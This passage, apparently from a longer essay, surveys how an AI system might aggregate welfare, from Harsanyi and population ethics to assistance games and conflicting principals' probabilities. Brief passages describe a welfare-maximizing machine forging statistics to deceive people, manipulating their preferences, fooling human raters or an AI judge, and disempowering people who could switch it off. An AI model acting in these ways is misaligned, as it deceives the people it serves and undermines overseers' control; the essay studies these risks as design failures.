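A programmer who accepts Harsanyi's premises still has to find the weight to give each person's utility. Suppose a program must choose between options A and B for Ann and Ben, and has a utility function for each that fits all their past choices.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ben, with his scale doubled | 0 | 1.6 |
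| New sum | 1 | 1.6 |

Doubling Ben's numbers does not change his own choices, but it changes the program's choice from A to B. More data on his behaviour could not show which scale is right. The programmer cannot stay neutral either, because adding the two columns as they stand already sets how much Ann's welfare counts relative to Ben's.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that a utilitarian needs to compare only people's gains and losses in utility, not their levels. Adding 100 to both of Ben's utilities would make the sums 101 and 100.8, so A would still have the higher sum. Rawls's rule of helping the worst off requires comparing levels, to identify who is worst off, but not gains and losses.

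One common fix is to give everyone the same range, with 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. The example then becomes a tie. But the same method would also give a tie if Ann needed option A to stay alive and Ben slightly preferred the curtains in option B, and two people who liked the curtains would outvote her. The result also depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose we add an option C that nobody wants, which is no better than B for Ann and dreadful for Ben, at −7.2 on his original scale. This widens Ben's range so much that the gap between A and B shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and A wins by 1.9 to 1. The programmer could instead set the range by the best and worst lives possible, but that assumes that everyone has the same capacity for welfare, which may not hold across species or for artificial minds.

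Equalizing variance, the average squared distance of someone's utilities from their mean, avoids relying on only their highest and lowest utilities. But it gives more weight to people who care about only a few of the options, which can also lead to bad choices. Suppose a canteen serves ten dishes. Five contain nuts, to which Ann is dangerously allergic, and Ben mildly dislikes one of the others, the lentil soup. If a program scores each person's good dishes 1 and bad dishes 0, then rescales the scores to a variance of 1, the gap between good and bad is 2 for Ann and about 3.3 for Ben. If only the soup and a nut curry are left, the program serves the curry because Ben's gap is larger. The weights would also change if the menu listed the soup under several names.

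Harsanyi relied on empathy to compare people's welfare. When he had a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, he would ask which of his friends would enjoy it most. He supposed that common psychological laws determine what each person gets from a situation, given their upbringing, genes and experience. Such judgements can therefore be true or false, even though people often get them wrong. He thought philosophers had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. But he admitted that if a group of people claimed to love a very esoteric kind of abstract art that left him cold, he might have no way to tell whether they were deceiving themselves. A program that learned to make these judgements from the majority could easily undervalue the group's studio when allocating space.

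Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, prefers a unit borrowed from the economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. This unit at least refers to something people experience. Greaves doubts that the number of such steps would track how much a change matters. If a trained taster perceives forty grades of pleasure in wine and another drinker perceives four, the taster's pleasure would count for ten times as much by Ng's measure.

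The amount people would pay for something is the easiest measure of welfare to collect, but it favours people with more money. Ben might offer $1,000 for a nicer view from his hospital bed when Ann can afford only $50 for her insulin. Korinek and Balwit (2022) note in *Aligned with Whom?* that if the program treats utility as proportional to consumption, it will maximize total consumption regardless of who consumes.

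The programmer could avoid comparing people's welfare and use only each person's ranking of the options. But three people can rank three options so that a majority prefers A to B, another majority prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some such defect, unless it makes one person a dictator. Korinek and Balwit therefore suggest that an AI system follow society's preferences only where nearly everyone agrees, such as on the value of saving lives. The system then has a partial ranking, with gaps wherever people disagree.

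### Populations of different sizes

Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, also argues for gaps, but for a reason that would remain even if everyone's welfare were perfectly comparable. Harsanyi's theorems assume a fixed population. A program that allocates doctors' time, laboratory tests and money affects how long people live and whether they have children, so it also influences who will exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems to the effect that no ranking of populations can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions. The simplest one that Eckersley discusses involves populations like these:

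| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| W | A million people at welfare 100 |
| X | The same million at 101, and a vast number of others at 1 |
| Y | As many people as X, all at 2 |
| Z | As many people as X, all at 3 |

X is at least as good as W, because everyone in W gains and the extra people have lives worth living. If the extra group is large enough, Y is at least as good as X, because it makes many people better off and only a few worse off, and leaves everyone equal. Z is better than Y, because everyone in it is better off. So Z is better than W. But most people also think that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. If we take W to be that population, W is at least as good as Z, which contradicts the previous conclusion, so these four judgements can't all be true.

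Maximizing total welfare means giving up the preference for W over Z, a result philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximizing average welfare means denying that X is at least as good as W. Worse, it favors adding a few people in agony to a very happy population over adding a great many people almost as happy as the rest, when the smaller group lowers the average less.

Eckersley argues that a system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should therefore not have a single welfare function. Learning the function from human feedback would not help, because a learned function that ranks every pair of outcomes must still violate one of the conditions. Giving total and average welfare fixed weights doesn't help much either, because with weights that look sensible for today's population, the average may count for almost nothing once the population grows.

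One can also reject one of the four judgements, as the philosopher Michael Huemer does in accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into a machine while people disagree so much about which one is right. Eckersley's argument against a single function therefore depends on this disagreement as well as on the theorem, and a designer who was justifiably confident in Huemer's answer could ignore that argument.

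He proposes making the objective uncertain instead. In one version, the system ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others undecided. He proves that it must be unsure about at least two of the four comparisons to escape the contradiction. If it were unsure only about W and Z, the other three judgements would still together imply that Z is better.

In the other version, the system assigns a probability to each judgement that one outcome is better than another. Whatever the correct ranking is, it conflicts with at least one of the four judgements, so their probabilities of being wrong must add up to at least 1. The system must therefore give at least one of them a 25 percent or greater chance of being wrong. For a cycle of *k* comparisons, that minimum is 1/*k*.

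Such a system still has to act, and Eckersley suggests that it might take the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask a human. If no human is available, it could choose at random, search for a clearly better option or do nothing, though he admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is also a decision, since a hospital program that can't choose between two patients and leaves a bed empty has denied the bed to both. The programmer also has to avoid scoring each option under every candidate theory and averaging the scores by probability, because that would produce a single welfare function again.

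Eckersley also hopes that uncertainty would make powerful systems safer. He conjectures that systems with certain, open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower other agents, and that systems with uncertain objectives will not, unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, and the exception is large, because people who can switch a machine off threaten almost any objective it might have, even if its objectives are uncertain.

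## Attempts to define preferences or happiness formally

Harsanyi's theorems start from a list of people and a utility function for each. A machine that had to maximize welfare in the physical world would have neither, so it would need a way to tell which objects have welfare and what is good for them. One approach is to define preferences or happiness in terms of physics, so that a powerful enough computer could in principle calculate them. Another is to have the machine learn preferences by watching people.

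### Preferences in a world of cells

Caspar Oesterheld (2016), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, took the first approach. He models the world as a cellular automaton, a set of cells, each in one of a few states, with a fixed rule that determines every cell's next state from the current states of the cells. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, in which shapes made of black squares move and multiply across a grid. The model describes such a world only in terms of structures (any finite set of cells together with their states) and histories (everything that happens in the world from start to finish), without labelling anything as a person.

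To work out what a structure wants, Oesterheld treats every possible utility function as a hypothesis about it. He imagines that a roughly rational designer chose the structure *s* in order to maximize some utility function *u*, and applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for judging hypotheses by evidence:

*P*(*u* | *s*) = *P*(*s* | *u*) × *P*(*u*) / *P*(*s*)

Here *P*(*s* | *u*) is the chance that a designer with goal *u* would pick this structure, *P*(*u*) is how plausible the goal is to begin with (simpler goals get more), and *P*(*s*) is the overall chance of the structure across all goals. The structure's welfare in a history *h* is the average of *u*(*h*) over all utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. The value of the history is the total for every structure at every time *t*:

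*W*(*h*) = Σₜ Σₛ Σᵤ *P*(*u* | *s* at *t*) × *u*(*h*)

In a small invented example of this method, a structure has three cells, each on or off, which gives eight possible patterns, and a "lamp" cell sits beside it. Two of the patterns turn the lamp on, four turn it off and two leave it unchanged. There are only three possible goals: lamp on (utility 1 if it is on, 0 if off), lamp off (the reverse) and indifference (0 either way). Their prior probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A designer who wants the lamp on picks each of the two patterns that turn it on with probability 1/2, one who wants it off picks each of the four that turn it off with probability 1/4, and an indifferent one picks each of the eight with probability 1/8. For a pattern that turns the lamp on, the probability that it "wants" the lamp on is (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/2), or 2/3.

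| What the pattern does | Wants lamp on | Wants lamp off | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the lamp on | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Turns the lamp off | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If one pattern of each of the first two kinds sits beside the same lamp, a history with the lamp on scores 2/3 and a history with it off scores 1/2. The second pattern counts for less because more patterns behave as it does. Oesterheld wants this because almost everything increases entropy, or disorder, and we would not say that any particular animal is trying to. But it makes a preference's weight depend on how clear the evidence for it is, and hardly at all on how much the preference matters to the structure that has it.

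The sum has other odd effects. A structure that lasts a hundred steps counts a hundred times. Because every finite set of cells is a structure, a version of the formula for our world would count Ada, Ada without her left thumb, and Ada together with her chair as separate structures.

Nobody could calculate the total. A row of 100 cells contains about 10³⁰ sets of cells, and for each set the formula adds up infinitely many utility functions. For *P*(*u*), Oesterheld suggests Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a short computer program can describe, but no program can compute this prior exactly. *P*(*s* | *u*) depends on what a rational designer would choose, and decision theorists still disagree about that. The total may also be infinite, in which case Oesterheld would compare two histories term by term, though the order of the terms can affect the answer. Using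 the formula in the real world would also require full information about every particle.

Oesterheld admits all this, and that he sets aside the problem of scaling one individual's utilities against another's. His most worrying admission is that trivial structures with trivial preferences might dominate the total. This is hard to check because nobody can compute the formula.

### Happiness as believing that one's preferences are satisfied

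In *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), Oesterheld adapted the formula for hedonists. He relied on a view called attitudinal hedonism, on which people are happy to the extent that they believe their preferences are satisfied. He therefore replaced *u*(*h*), how good the history really is by the agent's lights, with the value one would expect from the agent's physical state alone:

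*H* = Σᵤ *P*(*u* | *a*) × E[*u*(*h*) | *a*]

His example is Anna, whose main goal in life is to preserve the environment. She has read the statistics, visited the Arctic and talked to experts, and all of this has left traces in her brain. If someone examining those traces would conclude that the environment is in bad condition, Anna counts as unhappy under the formula.

A machine that maximized *H* could cheer Anna up by protecting forests, but it might be easier to forge the statistics and show her the one forest still standing. The forgery would achieve nothing under the earlier formula, because Anna's preference is about the forests. A committed hedonist might accept the forgery, as some accept Nozick's experience machine, but anyone else would have to treat *H* as at most one part of welfare.

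*H* doesn't quite measure how Anna feels. On Oesterheld's account, her brain state counts as a belief that the forests are thriving if such brain states usually occur in histories where the forests are thriving. If forgery became the usual cause of cheerful memories, those memories would stop being evidence of healthy forests, and Anna's score would fall even though she felt as cheerful as ever. But a machine would still gain by deceiving only a few people.

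Oesterheld describes a similar gap with Bob, whose information implies a 0.01 percent risk of dying in a car crash next year. Bob thinks he is a better driver than most and puts the risk at 0.0001 percent, so he is happier than the formula implies. The formula also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, even though lottery winners soon get used to their money. Mayank Daswani and Jan Leike propose a rival definition for reinforcement learners, which measures happiness by how far rewards exceed expectations. A machine that maximized happiness in this sense would have a reason to keep everyone's expectations low.

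### Learning preferences by watching

The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts that people can state their values well enough to program them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its main evidence about them is human behaviour. He expects this initial uncertainty to make machines more deferential and easier to control.

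The formal version is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human and a robot play it as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting situation and a number or set of numbers, θ, that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot knows only how likely each value is.
2. Both observe the situation, and both act.
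3. The robot updates its beliefs about θ in the light of what the human did.
4. Both get the same reward, which depends on θ, and the game continues from the new situation.

In their example, the human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose it expects her to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if θ is above 2/3. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3 and acts on the average, 1/6. It then makes 90 staples, because they are worth 75 and 50 of each item would be worth 50.

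The human also has a reason to teach the robot. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each only 1.00, so if she were alone she would make two staples. But then the robot would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each, so that the robot makes 50 of each. A robot that assumes people always do what is best for them at the moment will misinterpret choices made to teach it.

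At the end of this game, when the robot can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximize reward for the average θ, so it acts exactly like a robot that is certain θ is 1/6. Eckersley warned programmers to avoid this kind of averaging. The robot also has no uncertainty about whether satisfying preferences is the right goal.

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the player sees the blueprint of the house. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong. The researchers' method learns to predict the goal separately from choosing what to do.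 With a simulated player, their assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would remove similar ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games will replace reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's responses and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. Raters can be fooled, so this training can reward a system for only seeming helpful. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the person really gets what she wants. In Minecraft, the software can calculate this reward by checking each block against the blueprint. But Ada has no blueprint of a good week,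 so a system helping her would need another source of reward. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having a second language model judge whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant that could fool this judge would still be rewarded for only seeming helpful.

More recent work has improved the mathematics. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human takes account of what the robot already believes when deciding how to act. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn together over many rounds and compares their total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best joint strategy would have earned. Both papers still treat the human's preferences as information she already has and the machine lacks, so they don't address whether satisfying those preferences would be good for her.

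### Several people and one robot

With several people, the robot needs a rule for combining their preferences. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, consider the sum of everyone's rewards and the reward of the worst-off person. Under either rule the game stops being fully cooperative, because each person wants the robot to favour her. (If the sum includes strangers, the robot may even leave its owner to help someone needier.)

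Suppose Ann and Ben share the stationery robot and tell it their values of θ, which are 0.3 for Ann and 0.8 for Ben. If both are honest, the robot makes 50 of each item, which gives the highest total value, 100, split equally between them. But if Ann claims that paperclips are worthless to her, 90 staples appear to be worth 108 in total, so the robot makes those. Their actual value is 63 to Ann and 18 to Ben.

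In a simulation by Fickinger and colleagues, people showed a robot what they wanted by moving around a grid. They did best by demonstrating honestly when their partner had similar tastes, but did better by misleading the robot when their partner's tastes were very different. The paper also adapts a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to cases where people care much more about what the robot does later than about their own demonstrations. For a non-random rule to always give each person a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, it must either limit the robot to two possible courses of action or let one person choose for everyone.

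People have less reason to lie about their preferences when lying can leave them worse off. If someone had to show their preferences by making real paperclips and staples, exaggerating could leave them with things they didn't want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that people reveal their preferences honestly if they get a large enough share of the total reward from their own work. This works well for a shared workshop, but it becomes less useful as machines do more of the work, and a machine powerful enough to maximize everyone's welfare would be doing nearly all of it.

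### Mistaken, cruel and adapted preferences

Even if a machine could learn everyone's preferences perfectly, it might be wrong to satisfy them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that people want things that harm them, because of addiction, ignorance or short-sightedness. The standard reply is to satisfy informed preferences instead, the ones people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned well. Harsanyi took this view.

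The machine then has to tell mistakes from unusual tastes, which it can't do from behaviour alone. In the lamp example, a pattern that turns the lamp off could be a failed attempt to turn it on. Oesterheld's formula makes this unlikely only by assuming a competent designer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations isn't enough, because it can't even rule out that people consistently choose what they want least. More data does improve predictions. In the Minecraft study, simulated players trained only to earn the highest reward predicted real players poorly, and those trained on recordings of people did much better. But the recordings don't show which odd moves were mistakes.

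Other preferences are cruel. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, asks why a preference utilitarian should not throw a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans would enjoy watching. Harsanyi had already addressed such cases in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) by excluding antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, which doesn't require us to help anyone hurt others.

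This works for bloodthirsty Romans, but not for Romans who bear the Christians no ill will and merely enjoy watching lions run. Enough of them could still outweigh the victims. Tasioulas's underlying complaint is that adding up preferences overrides people's rights, and the exclusion adds no rights. The exclusion also fits awkwardly with Harsanyi's own theorem. Two feuding neighbours might each gladly lose a fence to see the other lose one. A ranking that ignores malice would keep both fences, against both neighbours' wishes, and so would violate the Pareto principle. Applying that principle only to the preferences that remain after the exclusion would avoid the violation, but someone would have to decide which preferences those are.

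Adapted preferences are harder still. Gabriel quotes Sen's observation that people with little hope or opportunity may reconcile themselves to having less than others would accept. Suppose a woman's family has never let her study, and she has stopped wanting to. A robot that watched her would see no interest in books and bring her none. Telling her more facts might not help, because her preference may not rest on a factual mistake. If she is content, measuring her happiness may not reveal the problem either. An objective-list theorist can say that she is missing something, but must set aside her own preferences to do so.

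### Preferences that the machine changes

A machine can also satisfy preferences by changing them. If its score depends on how much of what people want they have at the end of the week, it can raise the score by helping Ada finish her timetable or by persuading her to want an easier hobby. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that even a system that optimizes for people's current preferences may shift or manipulate those preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assistance game can't represent this, because θ stays fixed throughout. A robot designed for the game would assume that whatever Ada did after it persuaded her revealed what she had wanted all along.

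Oesterheld's formula does better in one respect. It treats Ada at each moment as a separate structure whose preferences cover the whole history, so what she wanted on Monday still counts after the machine changes her mind on Tuesday. But her new preferences count too, and they count again for every later structure that has them. The machine could score higher by creating enough easily satisfied preferences to outweigh the original ones.

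One could instead score the machine only by the preferences Ada had before it arrived. It would then have no incentive to manipulate her, but it would also have no reason to help her with any interest she took up later. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people sometimes change their preferences on purpose, for example by practising an art form until they learn to appreciate it. Averaging over a person's past, present and future selves requires a weight for each. A better rule would allow legitimate changes and forbid the others, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that there is no obvious way to tell them apart. Until someone finds one, a designer would be wise to limit how much a system can influence the people whose preferences it is trying to satisfy.

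### How many things have preferences

If acting as though it had a goal is enough for something to have preferences, a great many things have them. A thermostat, for example, acts as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees. Oesterheld accepts a graded version of this conclusion. He thinks life, sentience and personhood would be very difficult to define in physical terms, so he includes every structure and hopes that the irrelevant ones will come out as indifferent. The lamp example gives some reason to doubt that they will, because three cells with no inner life came out as two-thirds likely to want the lamp on.

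The obvious alternative is to count only beings that have experiences. Several respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, thought that welfare requires consciousness, though the survey left open the possibility that having goals or preferences could be enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines whether consciousness is necessary, and argues that uncertainty about the welfare of AI systems should greatly change how people treat them. A designer who wanted to count only conscious beings would need a test for consciousness that a machine could apply, and there is no agreed test. Software is easy to copy, so if simple programs with preferences count, a machine could raise the total by running a billion programs whose only preference is to be running.

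### Roles, values and participation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. They argue that people's preferences derive from their values and reasons, and that a system should follow the standards appropriate to its role. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, should admit that it is unsure what a user wants, leave hard choices to the user, avoid manipulating them, and refuse to harm others on their behalf. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much existing training already works like this. When raters judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmless, they apply a standard rather than their own taste in reading.

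A utilitarian could agree with most of this and recommend good-assistant norms as a decision procedure, much as most utilitarians recommend ordinary rules for everyday life. They would still disagree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues about how to choose the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate and agree on them, while a utilitarian would want whichever norms produce the most welfare, even if not everyone agreed to them.

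Tasioulas goes further and rejects the maximizing standard itself. He holds that well-being and morality involve many values with no common scale. He also thinks procedures matter apart from their results, and that a robot judge could pass fairer sentences yet still deprive defendants of something important by denying them the judgement of a fellow citizen. He objects that if welfare were pleasure or satisfied preferences, a government could provide it by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. In his view, living well requires actively engaging in worthwhile activities.

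A preference utilitarian can answer some of this by counting preferences about procedures, such as a defendant's wish for a human judge. This doesn't cover a defendant who has been talked into not caring who judges her, and Tasioulas would say that she is still missing something. The drug is a better objection to hedonism than to preference theories, unless it also removes people's desire for anything else.

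### What an objective list would need

Gabriel thinks a person's objective interests are a better target than her preferences. A system that served those interests would not help her harm herself, and he believes people disagree less about the core of well-being than about what it is rational to want. He mentions health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth.

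To turn such a list into an objective, a programmer would need a measure for each item. Blood tests can measure much of what matters for nutrition, but a count of messages exchanged would be a poor measure of friendship, and a machine could easily inflate it. The programmer would also need a rule for combining the items. Adding the scores would let enough food and shelter make up for having no friends at all, while multiplying them would give any life with a zero for friendship a total of zero, however high its other scores. Someone who agrees with Tasioulas that the goods have no common scale would want a partial ranking instead.

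People may not want some of the goods that a machine maximizes for them. Ada is lukewarm about seeing her daughter, and a machine that maximized her score for relationships might keep arranging visits. One alternative, drawn from the human development approach in economics, which Gabriel discusses, is to score what people are able to do. Ada would then get full marks for relationships as long as she could see her daughter whenever she liked. This would protect her from unwanted visits, but the machine would have to estimate what she could do in circumstances that may never arise.

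Recent proposals use the term "flourishing" for the same ideas. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. It describes the main theories of well-being as parts of a virtuous cycle, in which good character helps people achieve worthwhile goals, and these bring satisfaction and happiness. But the theories can conflict, and then the choice between them matters. For Ada, one supports a sedative, another a timetable and a third a visit from her daughter, and she can't have all three at once.

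*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes measures of flourishing as success criteria for AI and whole economies, in place of narrow measures such as output and profit. It warns that AI magnifies whatever objective people build into it, so small errors in the objective can cause large distortions. The same warning applies to a flourishing score, which would have to rely on surveys and statistics that a capable system could learn to influence.

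Gabriel adds that even a perfect measure of interests would be incomplete, because blaming an innocent person to prevent a riot might serve a society's collective interest. He therefore prefers to align AI with moral principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair. A consequentialist would reply that this gives up the best outcome for the sake of agreement. Gabriel would probably accept that, since he doesn't think the task is to find the true moral theory and build it into machines.

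## Uncertain outcomes and whose probabilities to use

A perfect measure of welfare would not be enough for a machine to decide how to act, because the machine could rarely predict with certainty what each act would lead to. Consequentialists give two accounts of the right choice in that situation. On the objective account, the right act is the one that in fact turns out best. On the expected-value account, it is the act whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by their probabilities.

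### The doctor and the three drugs

Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) separates the two accounts with a case in which a doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which. Suppose a cure is worth 10 points, partial relief 8 and death −1,000.

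| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| C | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |

The doctor should obviously prescribe A, even though she is certain that one of the other drugs would do better. A is the wrong choice on the objective account, and she cannot tell which drug is the right one.

She also should not choose the drug most likely to turn out best, because that rule would exclude A, which has no chance of being best. Eckersley proposed this kind of rule for moral uncertainty, to apply only when one option leads by a set margin, but it would be dangerous in medicine. If B were 70 percent likely to be the cure, it would lead by a wide margin, but its expected value would still be −293.

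Training could introduce a similar mistake. Suppose a hospital labels each old record with the drug that would have worked best for that patient, and trains a program to predict the label. The program will never prescribe A, because A is never the label. A program scored on simulated patients' outcomes would learn to prescribe A.

A defender of the objective account can treat it as a criterion of rightness and let the doctor choose by expected value. The doctor would then act wrongly but blamelessly. Hajek, in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, objects more basically that the objective account relies on a startling assumption about what would have happened if people had acted otherwise. Martin Peterson has proposed judging acts on several dimensions, including risk, but Andrić and Tanyi (2015), in *Multi-Dimensional Consequentialism and Risk*, argue that this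 removes none of the major problems they find in the objective and expected-value accounts.

Jackson wanted to explain why morality allows people to favour their family and friends. People can better predict what will help their family and friends than what will help strangers, so their efforts to help them have a higher expected value. This justification would not apply to a machine that knew as much about strangers as about its owner.

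### The machine's estimates and other people's

An expected value depends on whose probabilities are used. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, uses the degrees of belief of the person acting, and mentions that one could instead use the probabilities that person's evidence supports. An AI system acting for other people could also use the probabilities of its user, an expert or the public.

A small difference in probability can change which drug is better. On the points above, B beats A only if the chance that B is the cure exceeds about 99.8 percent. Suppose that after a new test the machine puts this chance at 99.9 percent and the patient puts it at 99 percent. Then B is worth 8.99 by the machine's estimate and −0.1 by hers. Both assign the same values to a cure, partial relief and death, so asking about her values would not explain why they rank the drugs differently.

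If the machine's estimates are more accurate, patients will do better on average when it uses them, which gives a utilitarian a strong reason to prefer them. But good calibration alone doesn't establish that they are more accurate. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply, so nine in ten of the events it calls 90 percent likely should occur. Suppose 10 in every 100 patients react badly to a drug. A program that gives everyone a 10 percent risk is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't identify which patients are at higher risk. A doctor picks out 20 of the 100, of whom 8 will react, and tells them their risk is 60 percent. Her figure is too high, since the true rate in that group is 40 percent, but she has found 8 of the 10 people who should avoid the drug.

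Calibration matters most here for probabilities close to 100 percent, where it is also hardest to check. Among a thousand similar patients, about one would die if the true chance of survival were 99.9 percent, and about ten if it were 99 percent, but a hospital may not have a thousand similar cases. The patient may also know something the machine doesn't, such as that B made her mother ill. The machine should treat her estimate as evidence before deciding that she is wrong, and it can show her its own estimate and its track record. If she doesn't change her mind, a utilitarian has to weigh the expected medical gain against the harm of overriding her, while someone who thinks the choice is hers by right would not weigh them.

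People can judge small risks poorly. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) cites one study in which many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. A health program that adopted the view from the first study would treat about ten permanent injuries in a thousand operations as no worse than none.

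A machine maximizing expected welfare can't ignore what people believe, even when they are wrong. If a town wrongly fears its tap water, the fear is unpleasant, and parents may give their children sugary drinks instead. The machine should count both effects without treating the water as poisonous. Experts are usually a better source of probabilities than the public, but the machine should ask them for a number, because an expert who calls the water "safe" has combined a probability with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

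### Several principals with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, examine what happens when an AI system's principals, the people it serves, assign different probabilities. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

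Alice and Bob could have the robot split the cake, which gives each of them 20. Or they could bet, with Alice getting the whole cake if it is red and Bob getting it if it is green. Alice thinks the cake is red with probability 0.9, and Bob thinks it is green with probability 0.9, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet and prefers it to splitting the cake.

A robot that used one shared set of probabilities and weighted both people equally would refuse. Whatever probability it gave to red, exactly one person would get the whole cake, for a total of 30, while splitting it gives 40. So the robot must either go against a unanimous preference or give up its shared probabilities. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this conflict is general. No method that combines a group's probabilities and utilities separately can always respect unanimous preferences, unless it takes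 its probabilities from one person. Philippe Mongin later reached a similar result from axioms that derive people's probabilities from their preferences.

Changing the weights doesn't help as long as they stay fixed. Once the robot has seen the cake, a weight on Alice above 2/3 gives her all of it, a weight below 1/3 gives Bob all of it, and anything in between splits it, whatever the colour. Critch and Russell show that the weights have to move. Their result concerns Pareto-optimal policies, those that nobody could improve for one principal, by that principal's own beliefs, without making things worse for the other by theirs. For the cake, the derivation runs as follows:

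1. Before seeing the cake, the robot needs a policy for each colour. If it may also choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes *w*₁E₁[*u*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*u*₂] for some weights. Alice's expectation E₁ uses her probabilities and Bob's E₂ uses his.
2. Each expectation splits by colour. Alice's is her probability of red times her utility from what the robot does with a red cake, plus her probability of green times her utility from what it does with a green one.
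3. What the robot does with a red cake affects only the red terms. On seeing red, it should therefore maximize *w*₁P₁(red)*u*₁ + *w*₂P₂(red)*u*₂.
4. With equal starting weights, the new weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1.

Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so she gets the cake. The weights are updated using the arithmetic of Bayes' theorem, but they measure how much each person counts rather than how likely anything is. If Alice and Bob gave every observation the same probability, the weights would never change, and the policy would maximize Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

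The robot has no beliefs of its own in this scheme. It must use each person's own beliefs to judge how much a decision benefits that person, as *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) also states. Even if the robot knew that the bakery made only red cakes, it would still have to let Bob bet on green, unless it told him first. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob already know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own, and they call this assumption critical.

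### Whether the shifting weights are fair

Alice and Bob chose the policy knowingly, and each expected to gain from it. If two companies with good lawyers made such a contract, the loser would have little to complain about.

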